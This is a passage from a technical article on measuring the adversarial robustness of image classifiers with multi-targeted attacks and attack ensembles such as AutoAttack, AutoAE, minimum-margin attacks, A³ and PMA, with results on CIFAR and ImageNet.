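About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the learned optimiser and one third from replacing the targets with diversified starts. Four of the 12 networks had been used to train MAMA. Its average gain over ODI was about 0.12 points both on those four and on the other eight, so the overlap does not seem to have inflated the result.

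Yang, Dong and colleagues also added a learned optimiser directly to a multi-targeted attack, training a separate optimiser for each of four defences and using 20 steps per run. The optimiser lowered accuracy by a further 0.07 to 0.13 percentage points, or about 7 to 13 of the 10,000 test images. The gains were similar when they added it to ODI and slightly larger, up to about half a point, when they added it to the DLR version of Auto-PGD. The optimiser helps with or without targets, but a tester has to train one or obtain one already trained.

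### Attacking through intermediate features

All the attacks described so far compute their loss from the network's final output. LAFEAT, from 2021, also uses latent features, which are the outputs of the network's intermediate layers. According to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, LAFEAT uses the gradients of these features to construct adversarial examples and gets past defences that include adversarial training more often than conventional attacks do.

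An attack can use features and targets together. The same survey describes another method that pushes latent features away from the distribution typical of the original class and towards that of a chosen target class. In a test of a defence, the features can only guide the search, because the attack must still make the model's final output wrong.

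## How are multi-targeted attacks combined with other attacks in an ensemble?

An attack ensemble runs several attacks on the same images and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. It leaves each attack unchanged, unlike the methods in the previous section, which change the loss, starting point or step rule within one attack. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, already contains two attacks that each try nine target classes. On ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, adding another multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack breaks only one or two more images in 10,000.

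### The worst-case rule

An ensemble counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Let Q(a, x) be 1 if attack a makes the classifier get image x wrong, and 0 if it doesn't. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, write the result of a whole ensemble as

Q(ensemble, x) = max over attacks a of Q(a, x)

One success is enough to make the maximum 1.

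Suppose a classifier gets ten test images right, and two attacks break six of them each:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | x | x | x | x | x | x | | | | |
| Attack B | | | | x | x | x | x | x | x | |
| A and B together | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | |

Suppose attacks A and B each break six of the same ten images, so each alone gives a robust accuracy of 40%. If together they break nine of the images, the combined robust accuracy is 10%. If both had broken the same six, it would have stayed at 40%. A tester therefore can't work out the combined accuracy from the separate ones.

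The rule needs to change if the classifier has a random component, because its answer to the same image can vary. Suppose such a classifier misclassifies an unaltered image 2% of the time. If a tester submits the image 50 times, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even without an attack. Croce and Hein therefore ran these classifiers five times on each altered image. For each test image, they kept the altered version that the classifier got wrong most often, and they reported the average accuracy on those versions. One randomised network had accuracies of 48.81%, 49.37% and 78.61% under three separate attacks and 45.56% under the combination.

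### PGD with a tenth loss

Gowal and colleagues tried a simple combination in their 2019 paper, which they called PGD+MT. It adds the margin loss to the list of losses that a multi-targeted attack uses. With ten classes, each pass makes nine targeted runs and one run on the margin loss:

```
for i = 1 to N:
    for j = 1 to C:
        if j = C:  loss ← margin loss
        else:      loss ← z_t − z_y, where t is the j-th wrong class
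        run K steps of PGD on this loss from a new random point
```

Because of a misprint, the paper's pseudocode selects the target with the index i, which counts the passes, instead of j. Code that followed it literally would aim all nine targeted runs of a pass at the same class, and would run out of classes after the ninth pass.

The extra run guards against cases where fixing the target hurts the attack. One such case is the earlier one-dimensional example with a dip, where PGD+MT would always succeed. On the three trained networks from the equal-budget tests, the extra run lowered accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points.

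Gowal and colleagues also pooled ordinary PGD, the multi-targeted attack and PGD+MT under the worst-case rule. On the TRADES network, accuracy was 53.05% under the pooled attacks and 53.07% under the multi-targeted attack alone. Pooling broke two more images out of 10,000 and used up to 560,000 gradient evaluations per image instead of 180,000. On MNIST, pooling reduced accuracy to 88.18%, breaking three more images than PGD alone.

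In the TRADES result, PGD broke 63 fewer images than the multi-targeted attack, and the multi-targeted attack missed at most two of the images that PGD broke. This is close to the case in the ten-image example above where one attack breaks a subset of the images the other breaks.

Gowal and colleagues conclude from the small gaps that their best attack on each dataset missed only a few adversarial examples. The gaps support this only for examples that some version of PGD can find. Tashiro and colleagues later used diversified starting points to lower accuracy on the same MNIST network to 88.13%, five images below the pooled figure.

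### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from attacks that search in different ways, so that they would be likely to fail on different images. All the settings are fixed:

| Attack | Information it uses | Work per image, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, untargeted | gradients | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss | gradients | 9 targets × 100 steps |
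| Targeted FAB | gradients | 9 targets × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | output scores only | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

Fixed settings remove a source of error because the tester no longer has to choose a step size for each new defence. Croce and Hein thought that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines often produced poor evaluations because no test worked reliably without such tuning. They kept cross-entropy in its untargeted form because it is widely used and gave the best results on randomised classifiers.

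#### FAB

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack searches for the smallest change that produces an error, whereas PGD searches for any error within a given limit. In a test with a limit of 8/255, FAB succeeds if the smallest change it finds is no larger than that.

FAB approximates the boundary between two classes as flat. Suppose an image has only three pixel values, the target's logit is 0.1 below the true class's, and the gradient of the target's logit minus the true class's is (3, −1, 1). Moving each pixel value by δ in the direction that favours the target raises this difference by about (3 + 1 + 1)δ = 5δ. The estimated distance to the boundary is then 0.1 / 5 = 0.02, which is less than 8/255, or about 0.031. Real boundaries curve, so FAB has to repeat the estimate from new points.

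The untargeted version makes this estimate for every wrong class at every step. This requires the gradient of each logit with respect to each pixel value, which is 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image and about 150 million for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image with 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary with one chosen class, so the amount of computation per run doesn't grow with the number of classes. This is one reason Croce and Hein chose it.

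FAB is unsuitable for randomised classifiers because it stops at or very near the decision boundary, where a small random variation in the output is often enough to make the classification correct again.

#### Square Attack

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's scores. At each step it changes the pixel values in a randomly placed square, queries the classifier, and keeps the change if the loss has improved. The squares start large and shrink in stages.

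This is usually a slower way to find errors than following a gradient. But gradient masking doesn't affect it.

### How much the four attacks gain together

These results are for five of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. Wang and Zhang (2019) trained the first network with a method called bilateral adversarial training. Pang and colleagues trained their network without adversarial examples.

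| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
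| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On Wang and Zhang's network, FAB was the strongest single attack and left 3,119 of the 10,000 test images unbroken. The four attacks together left 2,935, so the other three broke 184 images that FAB had not. A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 59.09%, close to the 58.6% that Wang and Zhang published.

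An ensemble also guards against the failure of a single attack. On the networks of Xiao and Pang, at least one attack failed almost completely while another worked. FAB failed on every image for Xiao's network, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Square Attack did best there, but its result still greatly overestimated the network's robustness. When Croce and Hein gave the attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

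The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. In the main tests, it was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on any network, while FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and the cross-entropy attack up to 89. The targeted DLR attack was the strongest, or tied for strongest, on 21 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255.

The other attacks therefore usually add little. On those 25 networks, the median difference between the full ensemble and its best single attack was 0.03 points, or three images. The difference exceeded one point on four networks, all with published accuracies more than 20 points too high. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore came on defences whose robustness had been greatly overstated. A tester usually can't tell in advance whether a new defence is one of these, so it is still worth running the whole ensemble.

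On MNIST, where targeted attacks had worked less well than untargeted ones, Square Attack made up for the weakness. It was the strongest or equal strongest of the four attacks on all nine networks, and the full ensemble lowered accuracy by at most about 0.2 points more. Croce and Hein could therefore keep the targeted versions of Auto-PGD and FAB for every dataset. The ensemble still left Mądry's network with accuracy above the 88.21% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with tuned PGD and far more computation.

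AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original publication for 48 of the 49 non-random networks in the main comparison, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the two published accuracies closest to AutoAttack's came from groups that had used a multi-targeted attack. Qin and colleagues had published 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%, the only case in which it did not lower the accuracy. They had used 200 steps and 180 restarts, which matches a multi-targeted attack with 20 restarts for each of nine classes. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues had published 56.30%, and AutoAttack gave 56.03%. AutoAttack lowered every other published accuracy in this set by at least 2.4 points.

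### Adding a multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack

Researchers label an evaluation "AA+MT" when it combines AutoAttack with a multi-targeted attack. The name appears in a large study of adversarial training at DeepMind. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks and used AA+MT as their main measure of robustness. They ran three attacks in sequence:

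- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps and five restarts;
- Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, with 100 steps and five restarts;
- the multi-targeted attack, with 200 steps and ten restarts.

This sequence leaves out FAB and Square Attack, so "AA" in the label stands for only part of AutoAttack. The DLR loss appears to have been the untargeted one, given the five restarts. If so, only the multi-targeted attack tried several classes in turn.

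The difference matters when one reads the results, because adding an attack to the complete AutoAttack could never raise the robust accuracy. In the 2020 study, AA+MT sometimes gives the higher figure:

| Network | AA+MT as run in 2020 | Complete AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest network | 57.14% | 57.20% |
| CIFAR-10, largest network, extra training data | 65.87% | 65.88% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 59.47% | 59.53% |
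| CIFAR-100, largest network | 30.67% | 30.03% |
| CIFAR-100, largest network, extra training data | 37.70% | 36.88% |
| MNIST | 96.38% | 96.34% |

On CIFAR-10, the shorter sequence was slightly stronger than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.64 and 0.82 points weaker. One possible reason is that AutoAttack's targeted attacks choose the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, while the shorter sequence's ten restarts may not be enough to cover all 99 wrong classes. This explanation assumes ten restarts in total, but the description of the attack is unclear and could also mean ten for every class. FAB or Square Attack may also have contributed to the difference.

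AA+MT was a much better test than a short run of PGD. Gowal and colleagues trained one network with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The network's accuracy was 71.08% under 20 steps of PGD and 60.63% under AA+MT. They think MART tends to produce a moderate form of gradient masking that makes weak attacks less effective.

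The stronger test can also make an improvement look larger. On SVHN, their best network beat an earlier method by 3.3 points under 40 steps of PGD (61.12% against 57.82%) and by 7.9 points under AA+MT (58.02% against 50.08%).

#### A test with the complete AutoAttack

In a later paper, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) measured more directly what a multi-targeted attack adds. They attacked four networks with AutoAttack, with the multi-targeted attack, and with both. They had trained two of the networks with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also disturbs the network's weights during training, and the other two with their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT).

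| Dataset and training | AutoAttack | Multi-targeted attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 56.17% | 56.17% | 56.15% |
| CIFAR-10, OA-AT | 58.04% | 58.06% | 58.03% |
| CIFAR-100, AWP | 29.92% | 29.92% | 29.91% |
| CIFAR-100, OA-AT | 30.35% | 30.49% | 30.34% |

Adding the multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points. In the first row, each attack broke two images that the other missed. The third row is unreliable, because the same paper elsewhere gives 29.59% for AutoAttack on that network. If that figure is right, the combined accuracy can't be as high as 29.91%.

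Addepalli and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack is enough for a reliable estimate, but their figures support only the narrower claim that a multi-targeted attack adds almost nothing to AutoAttack on networks of this kind. This is expected, because AutoAttack's two targeted attacks already cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10. The agreement isn't strong evidence that both attacks are near the true robust accuracy, because they rely largely on the same gradients and could miss the same images.

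The table also shows that the multi-targeted attack alone came within 0.02 points of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Similarly, Addepalli and colleagues found that GAMA-MT, the multi-targeted attack with a guiding term, reduced a smaller CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.90%, compared with 50.88% for AutoAttack and 55.37% for PGD with 50 steps and 1,000 restarts.

The two attacks can give very different results on the same network, however. On Adv-Interp, the plain multi-targeted attack of Ma and colleagues left an accuracy of 66.30%, while AutoAttack left 36.45%. Adding AutoAttack to a multi-targeted attack may therefore help a tester a great deal, though the reverse will probably help very little.

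### Choosing the attacks automatically

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. Liu and colleagues instead wrote a program, AutoAE, that assembles an ensemble from a list of candidates, including the attacks in AutoAttack. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps with the highest value of

(additional share of images broken) / (additional steps)

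It stops when no candidate breaks another image or when the next choice would exceed the total budget. It then removes any attack that also appears in the ensemble with at least as many steps.

The ten images from the start of this section show how this works. Attack A breaks images 1 to 6 and attack B breaks images 4 to 9. Suppose each takes 100 steps, and attack C breaks images 1 to 5 in 50 steps. AutoAE proceeds as follows:

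1. C breaks 5 images in 50 steps, or 0.1 per step. A and B manage only 0.06 per step, so AutoAE adds C.
2. B would now break 4 more images in 100 steps, and A only one more. AutoAE adds B.
3. A has nothing left to add, so AutoAE stops.

The resulting ensemble breaks nine images in 150 steps. Combining A and B would break the same nine but take 200 steps, even though A is stronger than C when each runs alone.

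The value of attack A fell from six images to one and then to zero as the ensemble grew. Under the worst-case rule, an image counts as broken once any attack breaks it, so an attack never adds more to an ensemble than it would have added to a smaller part of it. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that AutoAE's ensemble achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest success rate possible with the same candidates and number of steps. This guarantee is loose, given that good attacks differ by tenths of a percentage point. If the best possible ensemble broke 50% of the images, AutoAE's could break only 32% and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the network and images used to build the ensemble.

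The experiments are better evidence that the method works. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for the l-infinity limit and one for a Euclidean limit, each on a single CIFAR-10 network, and applied both unchanged to 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The ensembles matched or beat earlier ones on all but one defence, and on 29 they beat the best known result. RobustBench lists that best known accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure, so a stronger attack can correct an entry.

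One of those earlier methods was Composite Adversarial Attack, by Mao and colleagues (2021). As Liu and colleagues describe it, this method runs attacks in a chain, each starting from the altered image the previous one produced. An evolutionary search looks for chains that succeed often and take few steps. It returns a set of chains that balance these two aims differently, and the user has to pick one.

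A chain can break an image that none of its attacks would break alone. For example, the first stage of Margin Decomposition can find a good starting point for the second. But a chain can also fail on an image that one of its attacks would have broken from a fresh start. An ensemble never does worse than its best member, because its attacks don't affect one another.

### Ensembles that measure the smallest harmful change

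RobustBench's ranking of defences still relies on AutoAttack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the ranking tests each defence at a single limit ε, with a fixed amount of computation, and does not show how many adversarial examples it misses. Their alternative uses only attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest harmful change.

Suppose attack a finds that image x needs a change of size d_a(x). The ensemble keeps the smallest value for each image:

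d(x) = min over attacks a of d_a(x)

The robust accuracy at any limit ε is then the share of images with d(x) greater than ε. Images that the classifier gets wrong without any change have d(x) = 0. If one attack finds changes of 5/255 and 9/255 for two images, and another finds 7/255 and 6/255, the ensemble keeps the smaller change for each image, 5/255 and 6/255. This applies the worst-case rule to every limit at once. Both images count as broken at a limit of 8/255, but only the first does at 5.5/255.

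Some runs in the ensemble can target a chosen class. Scionis and colleagues count any misclassification in these runs as a success, so the target only guides the search, as in a multi-targeted attack.

To score an attack, they run every attack in a large collection and take the best result for each image. They call the resulting curve of robust accuracy against ε the attack frontier. The attack's score depends on how far its own curve lies above the frontier:

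score = (R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the frontier)

R is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the limit at which the frontier reaches zero. Suppose the accuracy is 90% and the frontier reaches zero at 20/255. In units of 1/255, R is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the area under the frontier is 8 and the area under the attack's curve is 9, the score is (18 − 9) / (18 − 8) = 0.9. A score of 1 means the attack did as well as the whole collection, which may have missed some adversarial examples.

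Scionis and colleagues build their ensembles much as AutoAE does, by adding whatever raises the average score most per additional query. They count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query, so a gradient evaluation uses two. An attack sometimes gets only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because running it longer would rarely have improved the result.

These ensembles were compared with AutoAttack on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences not used to build them. For changes measured by Euclidean length, an ensemble with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries at its usual limit. For changes measured by the l-infinity norm, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of the 13. The scores cover the whole range of limits, so we can't conclude from them that the ensembles would give a lower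 robust accuracy than AutoAttack at the single limit of 8/255.

The choice of limit, ε, also affects which defence looks best. When Scionis and colleagues changed the limit from RobustBench's usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking for Euclidean changes. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places under the l-infinity limit. A ranking from a multi-targeted attack at one ε may likewise not hold at another, even if more attacks are added at the first ε.

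## How is the cost kept down when a classifier has hundreds of classes?

The computation needed for a multi-targeted attack grows with the number of classes it targets. At 100 steps per target, attacking all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 takes 900 gradient evaluations per image, and attacking all 999 wrong classes of ImageNet takes 99,900. If every run fails on 2,500 ImageNet images, those images take about 250 million evaluations in total, compared with 2.25 million if the attack targeted only nine classes per image.

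### Stopping at the first success

Ending the attack on an image once one target succeeds does not weaken the attack, but it saves little computation against a good defence. Suppose a classifier gets 100 images right, and the attack tries nine targets in order of their logits. Thirty images break on the first target, five on the second, one on the third, and 64 never break. Stopping early reduces the number of runs from 900 to 30 + 10 + 3 + 576 = 619, and 576 of those are spent on the images that never break.

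If the list had all 999 wrong classes, early stopping would reduce the number of runs from 99,900 to 63,979. The percentage reduction cannot exceed the share of images on which the attack succeeds, which is 36% here, because every other image has to be tested against the whole list.

### Shortening the target list

Top-T selection targets only the T wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image, which also saves work on the surviving images. With T = 3, the example above needs 235 runs and still breaks all 36 images. On ImageNet, targeting nine classes instead of 999 reduces computation by a factor of 111.

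The risk is that the only reachable class ranks below the cut-off, as with the two photographs that Melamed and colleagues attacked successfully by aiming at the 18th- and 52nd-ranked classes. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022; a different group from the one that built AutoAE) provide some evidence on how often attacks succeed through low-ranked classes in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. They attacked 12 defended CIFAR-10 networks from random starting directions and grouped the successes by the rank of the class the network finally chose. The paper's supplementary material shows that on eight of the 12 networks, at least one success ended in the class with the lowest logit on the unaltered image.

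The supplement gives average starting weights for each rank, not counts of images. On several networks, the averages for the lowest ranks are far from zero for many classes at once, which suggests that they come from very few images. On FeaScatter and Adv-Interp, the weights of the uninvolved classes average close to zero even at the lowest rank, so many images probably ended there. The attack may also have been able to break some of these images through a higher-ranked class. Still, a short list looks riskiest on these two networks, whose published robustness was also far too high.

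### Why FAB needs a target

The number of classes matters even more for FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that looks for the smallest change causing a misclassification. At each step, untargeted FAB computes gradients that take up about 600 megabytes for one ImageNet image at four bytes per number, so a batch of 32 images would need about 19 gigabytes. Croce and Hein judged this prohibitive and didn't run untargeted FAB on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

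Targeted FAB, which considers one wrong class at a time, needs only about 0.6 megabytes per image however many classes there are. With nine targets, it reduced accuracy to 28.74% and 19.24% on two CIFAR-100 networks and to 28.4% on an ImageNet network. The targeted DLR attack reduced accuracy to 28.48%, 18.98% and 27.7% on the same networks, so the two attacks still performed similarly with many classes.

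### The minimum-margin attack

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines a short target list with early stopping. Its attack ranks the wrong classes by their scores on the unaltered image and targets them in that order until a run succeeds or the list ends. The attack maximises z_t − z_y, the loss Gowal and colleagues used, and takes its rule for halving the step size from Auto-PGD.

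The fastest version, MM3, uses three target classes with 20 steps each, so it needs at most 60 gradient evaluations per image, however many classes the classifier has. MM5 uses five targets with 20 steps each, and MM+ uses nine with 100 steps each.

Gao and colleagues tested six ways of rescaling the difference of logits on CIFAR-10 and kept the plain difference. With 20 fixed-size steps, the network misclassified 5,219 of 10,000 images when the attack used the plain difference, 5,172 when it used a difference of probabilities and 5,078 when it used the targeted DLR loss. The plain difference succeeded on 143 images where DLR failed, and DLR succeeded on only two where the plain difference failed.

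#### Accuracy and time

The following results are for adversarially trained networks at ε = 8/255, with the time in seconds on one graphics card:

| Network | AutoAttack | MM3 | MM5 | MM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 46.12% (5,970 s) | 46.69% (126 s) | 46.34% (182 s) | 46.11% (1,421 s) |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 49.82% (40,178 s) | 50.26% (796 s) | 49.99% (1,342 s) | 49.82% (10,773 s) |
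| CIFAR-100 | 22.53% (2,967 s) | 22.98% (91 s) | 22.72% (137 s) | 22.53% (746 s) |
| SVHN | 47.36% (25,116 s) | 49.15% (332 s) | 48.69% (587 s) | 47.29% (4,431 s) |

The AutoAttack column shows the version with nine-target attacks, which Gao and colleagues call T-AA. Their main claim, that MM3 performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time, refers to a weaker version with untargeted DLR and FAB. Compared with T-AA, MM3 took between 1% and 3% of the time but overestimated robust accuracy by about half a point on three networks and by 1.8 points on SVHN. MM+ matched or beat T-AA on all four in 18% to 27% of the time.

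Leaving out FAB and Square Attack, which take up most of AutoAttack's running time, therefore did not weaken MM+ here. But these four networks had ordinary adversarial training, and Square Attack is mainly useful against gradient masking.

#### How many targets does it need?

Gao and colleagues also compared short lists of targets with complete ones. On CIFAR-100, running the attack on three targets took 3.1% of the time needed for all 99, roughly in proportion to the number of runs. By their measure of reliability, three targets achieved 99.5% of what the complete list did, and five achieved 99.8%. If that measure is the attack's success rate, using only three targets lowered it by about 0.4 percentage points.

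A better ranking could recover part of this loss. Gao and colleagues tried ranking the classes on an image that they had already attacked. The figures below are robust accuracies with 20 fixed-size steps per target:

| Dataset | Three targets, ranked on the unaltered image | Three targets, ranked after one gradient step | Three targets, ranked after 20 PGD steps | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
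| CIFAR-10 | 48.23% | 48.05% | 47.92% | 47.81% |
| SVHN | 52.45% | 52.07% | 51.97% | 51.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.92% | 23.63% | 23.57% | 23.51% |

Gao and colleagues call these improvements limited and recommend the unaltered image because it requires no extra computation. That seems too cautious, since a single gradient step closed between 43% and 71% of the gap to nine targets. The step adds one evaluation to an attack that may use 60. A better ranking could matter more on ImageNet, where nine targets leave out 990 classes, but they didn't test this.

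### Better starting points and fewer images

Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), by Liu and colleagues, has no target list. It builds on output diversified initialisation (ODI), in which each restart first takes a few steps that raise a randomly weighted sum of the logits. Liu and colleagues found that the weights used in successful attacks followed a pattern specific to each network. On most networks, the average weight was negative for the true class and positive for the class the network ended up predicting. On a few, including FeaScatter and Adv-Interp, the true class's average weight was also positive, which Liu and colleagues think may result from gradient masking.

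A³ uses this pattern as follows:

1. The first restart draws all the weights at random, as ODI does.
2. A³ adds up each class's weights over the successful attacks and keeps only the sign of the sum.
3. In later restarts, A³ draws the true class's weight from −0.5 to 0.1 if its sign is negative, or from −0.1 to 0.5 if it is positive.
4. It gives one randomly chosen wrong class a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, according to that class's sign, and draws the remaining weights at random.

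If the true class has a negative sign and the chosen class has a positive sign, the first few steps resemble a short targeted run towards a random class. The attack then continues with the ordinary margin loss.

A³ also stops attacking images that look hard to break. At each restart, it ranks the surviving images by margin loss, drops a growing share from the bottom, and runs more steps on the rest. Liu and colleagues based this on tests of five networks with up to 2,000 steps per image. After 100 steps, the images that would eventually break ranked in about the top 60% by loss, and they later rose to the top 5% or higher. A dropped image counts as robust, so wrongly dropping one can only make the reported accuracy too high.

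Liu and colleagues report that A³ used about a tenth of AutoAttack's iterations on average over nearly 50 defences and gave a lower robust accuracy every time. The reduction in computation was smaller on ImageNet. In the supplement's results for one network with 5,000 test images, robust accuracy was 38.12% under A³ and 38.14% under AutoAttack. A³ used 2.67 million forward passes to AutoAttack's 15.15 million (5.7 times fewer) and 1.31 million backward passes to AutoAttack's 3.82 million (2.9 times fewer). On another ImageNet network, the two attacks tied at 29.62%.

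A fixed target list keeps the number of forward passes from growing with the number of classes. AutoAttack made about 7,900 passes per surviving image on both this first ImageNet network and a CIFAR-10 network, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a different tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, which has almost the same name and the same abbreviation as Liu and colleagues' method. It searches for an attack that suits a particular defence by trying combinations of attack algorithms, losses and changes to the network, such as removing a layer that blocks gradients. On ten of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. It is mainly meant to find stronger attacks on unusual defences, while Liu and colleagues' method mainly reduces the work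 of a standard test.

### Measuring the margin in probabilities

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) makes a single untargeted run of 100 steps, so the number of gradient evaluations doesn't depend on the number of classes. Xie, Zheng and colleagues present it in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. Its loss is the margin loss computed on probabilities instead of logits, which Sriramanan and colleagues had already used in GAMA. PMA replaces GAMA's guiding term with the two stages of Margin Decomposition, with 25 steps in the first and 75 in the second.

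Write m for the leading wrong class. The loss is then p_m − p_y, and its gradient is

∇L = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_m · ∇(log p_m)

The first part is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, and the second is the gradient of cross-entropy aimed at class m. For the cat picture with logits (2, 1, −1), the combined gradient gives the cat logit a weight of −0.39, the dog logit 0.38 and the lorry logit 0.02. The plain margin loss would give the lorry logit no weight. As the dog's probability approaches the cat's, the weight on the lorry logit shrinks to zero, and the attack concentrates on the class closest to causing an error.

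Xie and colleagues tested 29 leading defences from RobustBench. In ordinary PGD, the probability margin gave a lower accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin on every network. On average, it lowered accuracy by 1.22 points more than the best of these losses on ImageNet, and by less on the CIFAR datasets. Probabilities did slightly worse than logits in the tests of Gao and colleagues, but those runs had fixed targets. PMA has to find the right class within a single run, and the small weights on other classes may help it do so.

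#### Comparison with nine targets

Robust accuracy under PMA was at most 0.37 points higher than under AutoAttack on any of the 29 networks, and slightly lower on two. On one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328.

Xie and colleagues added a second attack to PMA under the worst-case rule. They tried 16 candidates on CIFAR-10 networks, and a version of Auto-PGD with nine targets always helped most. This suggests that separate runs for each class still find errors that one good untargeted run misses. On the 11 ImageNet networks, adding this attack typically lowered accuracy by about 0.15 points, and by 0.43 at most. The combination, PMA+, beat AutoAttack by 0.02 to 0.15 points on all 29 networks and took about a quarter of the time.

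They also compared PMA with Liu and colleagues' A³ on seven CIFAR-10 networks, giving each attack 100 steps. All seven networks were more accurate under A³ than under PMA, by a median of about 1.2 points. However, A³ uses the results of earlier restarts to guide later ones, and 100 steps leave little room for restarts.

### A test on a million images

An attack that needs little computation makes much larger tests possible. Xie and colleagues assembled CC1M, a set of a million images from a public collection of captioned web pictures. They removed images without meaningful content and placeholders for missing pictures, then filtered out outliers using a statistical measure of how unusual each image was.

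These images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues measured relative robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the classifier's original prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. For five leading ImageNet defences, relative robustness under PMA fell from above 59% on ImageNet's test images to below 19% on CC1M, and the ranking of the defences changed.

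The number of images can't explain this gap, although Xie and colleagues describe it as one between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. On a random subset of 10,000 CC1M images, AutoAttack left accuracy between 16.3% and 17.6%, so a small sample already shows the drop. The kind of image is a more likely cause. Many web pictures probably don't fit any ImageNet class well, and a small change can easily alter an uncertain prediction. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two collections. The result casts doubt on whether robustness on ImageNet's test set carries over to other pictures, but it isn't a better estimate of robust accuracy on ImageNet.

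The test also shows why an attack that uses little compute still has to be strong. Under PGD on cross-entropy, one of the five defences appeared well ahead, with 29.5% against 22.8% for the next best. Under PMA, the same defence scored 17.4% and came second.

### Which savings keep the attack's strength?

Early stopping does not weaken the test. On the leading defences that Xie and colleagues tested, a strong untargeted run followed by nine targeted runs was also no weaker than AutoAttack, and it took a quarter of the computation. Leaving out the targeted runs usually raised the measured accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point or less.

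Using only three targets is riskier when the runs are also short, as the 1.8-point error on SVHN shows. Nine targets save the most computation on ImageNet, but the evidence for them is weakest there. None of these tests compared nine targets with all 999, so it is unknown how many ImageNet images can be misclassified only by targeting a lower-ranked class.

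## How should a multi-targeted attack be used to judge a defence, and what can it miss?

When a multi-targeted attack fails on an image, either the classifier is robust on that image or the attack was too weak. Robust accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, so a good testing procedure includes checks for weaknesses in the attack as well as in the defence.

### A testing procedure

1. Fix the threat model before running any attack, so that nobody can pick the limit at which the defence looks best. Then run the attack once at a very large limit as a check. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with a published accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every image the same grey, and a classifier with ten equally common classes is then right only 10% of the time. The published attack must have missed many errors.
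2. Tune ordinary PGD, trying several step sizes and at least one loss that doesn't use softmax. This gives a cheap baseline, without which one can't tell how much of a later drop comes from the targets.
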